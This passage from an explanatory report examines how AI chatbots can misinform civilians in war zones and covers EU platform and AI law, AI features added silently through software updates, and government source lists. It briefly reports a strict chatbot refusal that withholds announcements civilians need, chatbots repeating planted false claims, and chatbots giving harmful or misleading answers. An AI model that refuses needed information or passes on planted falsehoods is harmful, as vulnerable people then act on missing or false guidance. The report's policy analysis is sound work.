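Like any broad block on state-affiliated sites, a strict refusal such as Meta AI's can also withhold announcements that people in occupied towns need.

### EU laws on platforms and AI

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms and search engines, is broader. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine. According to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the additional duties, which include assessing and reducing risks to public security and from illegal content. The sanctions already applied when Reporters Without Borders ran its tests, but these duties did not. The group wants the Commission to investigate OpenAI, which has said it will look more closely at the findings.

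The designation rests on ChatGPT's search function, which had 159.1 million users in the EU, more than three times the threshold. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out that many ChatGPT answers involve no web search. They argue that the chat function may still count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI has to assess, but the Commission has not yet decided this. The designation will also let approved researchers request internal data, which they could use to test the survival questions that previous audits have neglected.

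The EU's AI Act is less useful here. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that use deliberately manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. This could cover an AI impostor that targets refugees in Poland, but probably not a general chatbot that repeats a planted claim by mistake. The Act also exempts systems used only for military or national security purposes. These EU laws do little to help someone asking a chatbot for a safe road in Sudan.

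### AI that nobody decided to adopt

Aid agencies may not know which of their systems use AI. Drawing on 70 interviews, Coppi (2026) finds that AI often arrives through updates and add-ons to software an agency already has (*Reinventing humanitarian aid procurement for the age of AI*, a study for the digital rights group Access Now). The agency may have checked the original product carefully, but nobody checks it again when the supplier adds a new feature.

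Access Now's *Buyer beware* describes an American nonprofit whose chatbot sent vulnerable users misleading and even harmful replies after an update switched on unexpected AI features. A similar update to a scripted crisis bot could suddenly remove its protection against false web pages.

Staff also adopt AI on their own. In a January 2026 survey cited in Alternatives Humanitaires' *Humanitarian artificial intelligence begins before the model* (2026), 95% of respondents used AI tools, but fewer than a quarter worked for an organisation with a formal AI policy. People interested in AI may have been more likely to answer, so the share of AI users across the whole sector could be lower than 95%.

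Coppi recommends that agencies assume any outside digital system may contain AI, especially if they cannot inspect it. Building tools on open-source software with trusted partners would reduce the risk most, but few agencies can afford it. A cheaper precaution would be a contract that requires suppliers to announce new AI features and leave them off until the agency has tested them.

SAFE AI, a project by CDAC Network, the Alan Turing Institute and Humanitarian AI Advisory, aims to give agencies shared standards for AI and ways to check tools against them. The framework is voluntary, so its influence will depend partly on whether donors require agencies to use it and pay for the checks.

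### What each organisation can do

Model developers have the most control over general chatbots. They can make chatbots show who made a claim and when, and refer people to a local hotline if the only source on an evacuation route is a party to the war. They can do this worldwide without waiting for a court to interpret EU sanctions.

Messaging platforms can remove copied bots and verify real ones, and they should give aid agencies a staffed contact point that can restore a genuine account within hours. In the EU, the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires services that host content to let people report illegal material. It also lets expert organisations apply to become "trusted flaggers", whose reports platforms must handle first. An aid agency or a partner could apply. These rules largely exclude private messages, so they would not cover a forged notice forwarded between relatives.

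Aid agencies are responsible for what their AI assistants tell people, but people who are misled may struggle to hold them to account. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer its chatbot had misinformed about fares, and rejected the argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own words. A refugee misinformed by a charity's chatbot might use similar reasoning. But UN agencies generally have immunity from national courts, so they need complaints procedures that can correct answers and compensate people.

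Governments can prosecute fraudsters and traffickers, enforce the emblem rules and keep phone networks running. They can also discipline their own officers for endangering civilians with false posts. This last duty is the hardest to enforce, because a government has to investigate its own side during a war.

### When a source list becomes censorship

Governments could also approve the sources that AI services may use. The strongest objection is that a government at war has military reasons to hide the truth. Suha stayed in Wad Madani because pro-army platforms were celebrating a victory. An army-approved list would probably have included those platforms and left out anyone reporting a retreat. A list approved by the rival RSF-led alliance could have included the appeal to go to Qarni.

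Ukraine has good reason to restrict Russian propaganda. DFRLab's *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026) describes Ukraine's 2017 ban on the Russian social networks VKontakte and Odnoklassniki. Ukrainian government bodies list media with clear ties to the Kremlin, while civil society groups publish "white lists" of outlets they consider accurate. Users can ignore a civil society group's list, but if the state required every chatbot to follow its own, an outlet that had angered the army could disappear from the answers without readers noticing.

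International human rights law allows governments to restrict speech for national security, but only if the restrictions are based in law, necessary and proportionate. In a 2017 joint declaration, free-speech monitors from the UN and three regional bodies rejected general bans on vague categories such as "false news". A government can more easily justify excluding named sites, with published evidence that a hostile state secretly runs them, than giving officials the power to exclude whatever they call unreliable.

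Using no lists can also favour one side, since an unrestricted chatbot may find only the planted page. The operator can reduce the danger of censorship by keeping the final decision away from the warring parties, publishing its reasons for excluding a source and letting that source appeal. An independent auditor could check the list of approved local sources in private, because publishing it could expose them to attack.

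Governments still need to reach people quickly. A city council knows when its shelters open, so an assistant should normally pass on the times it gives. Officials have an interest in what people believe about who controls a road, so for those claims the assistant can show the government's notice, with its date and source, alongside any conflicting report. That lets the government warn people without suppressing other accounts.
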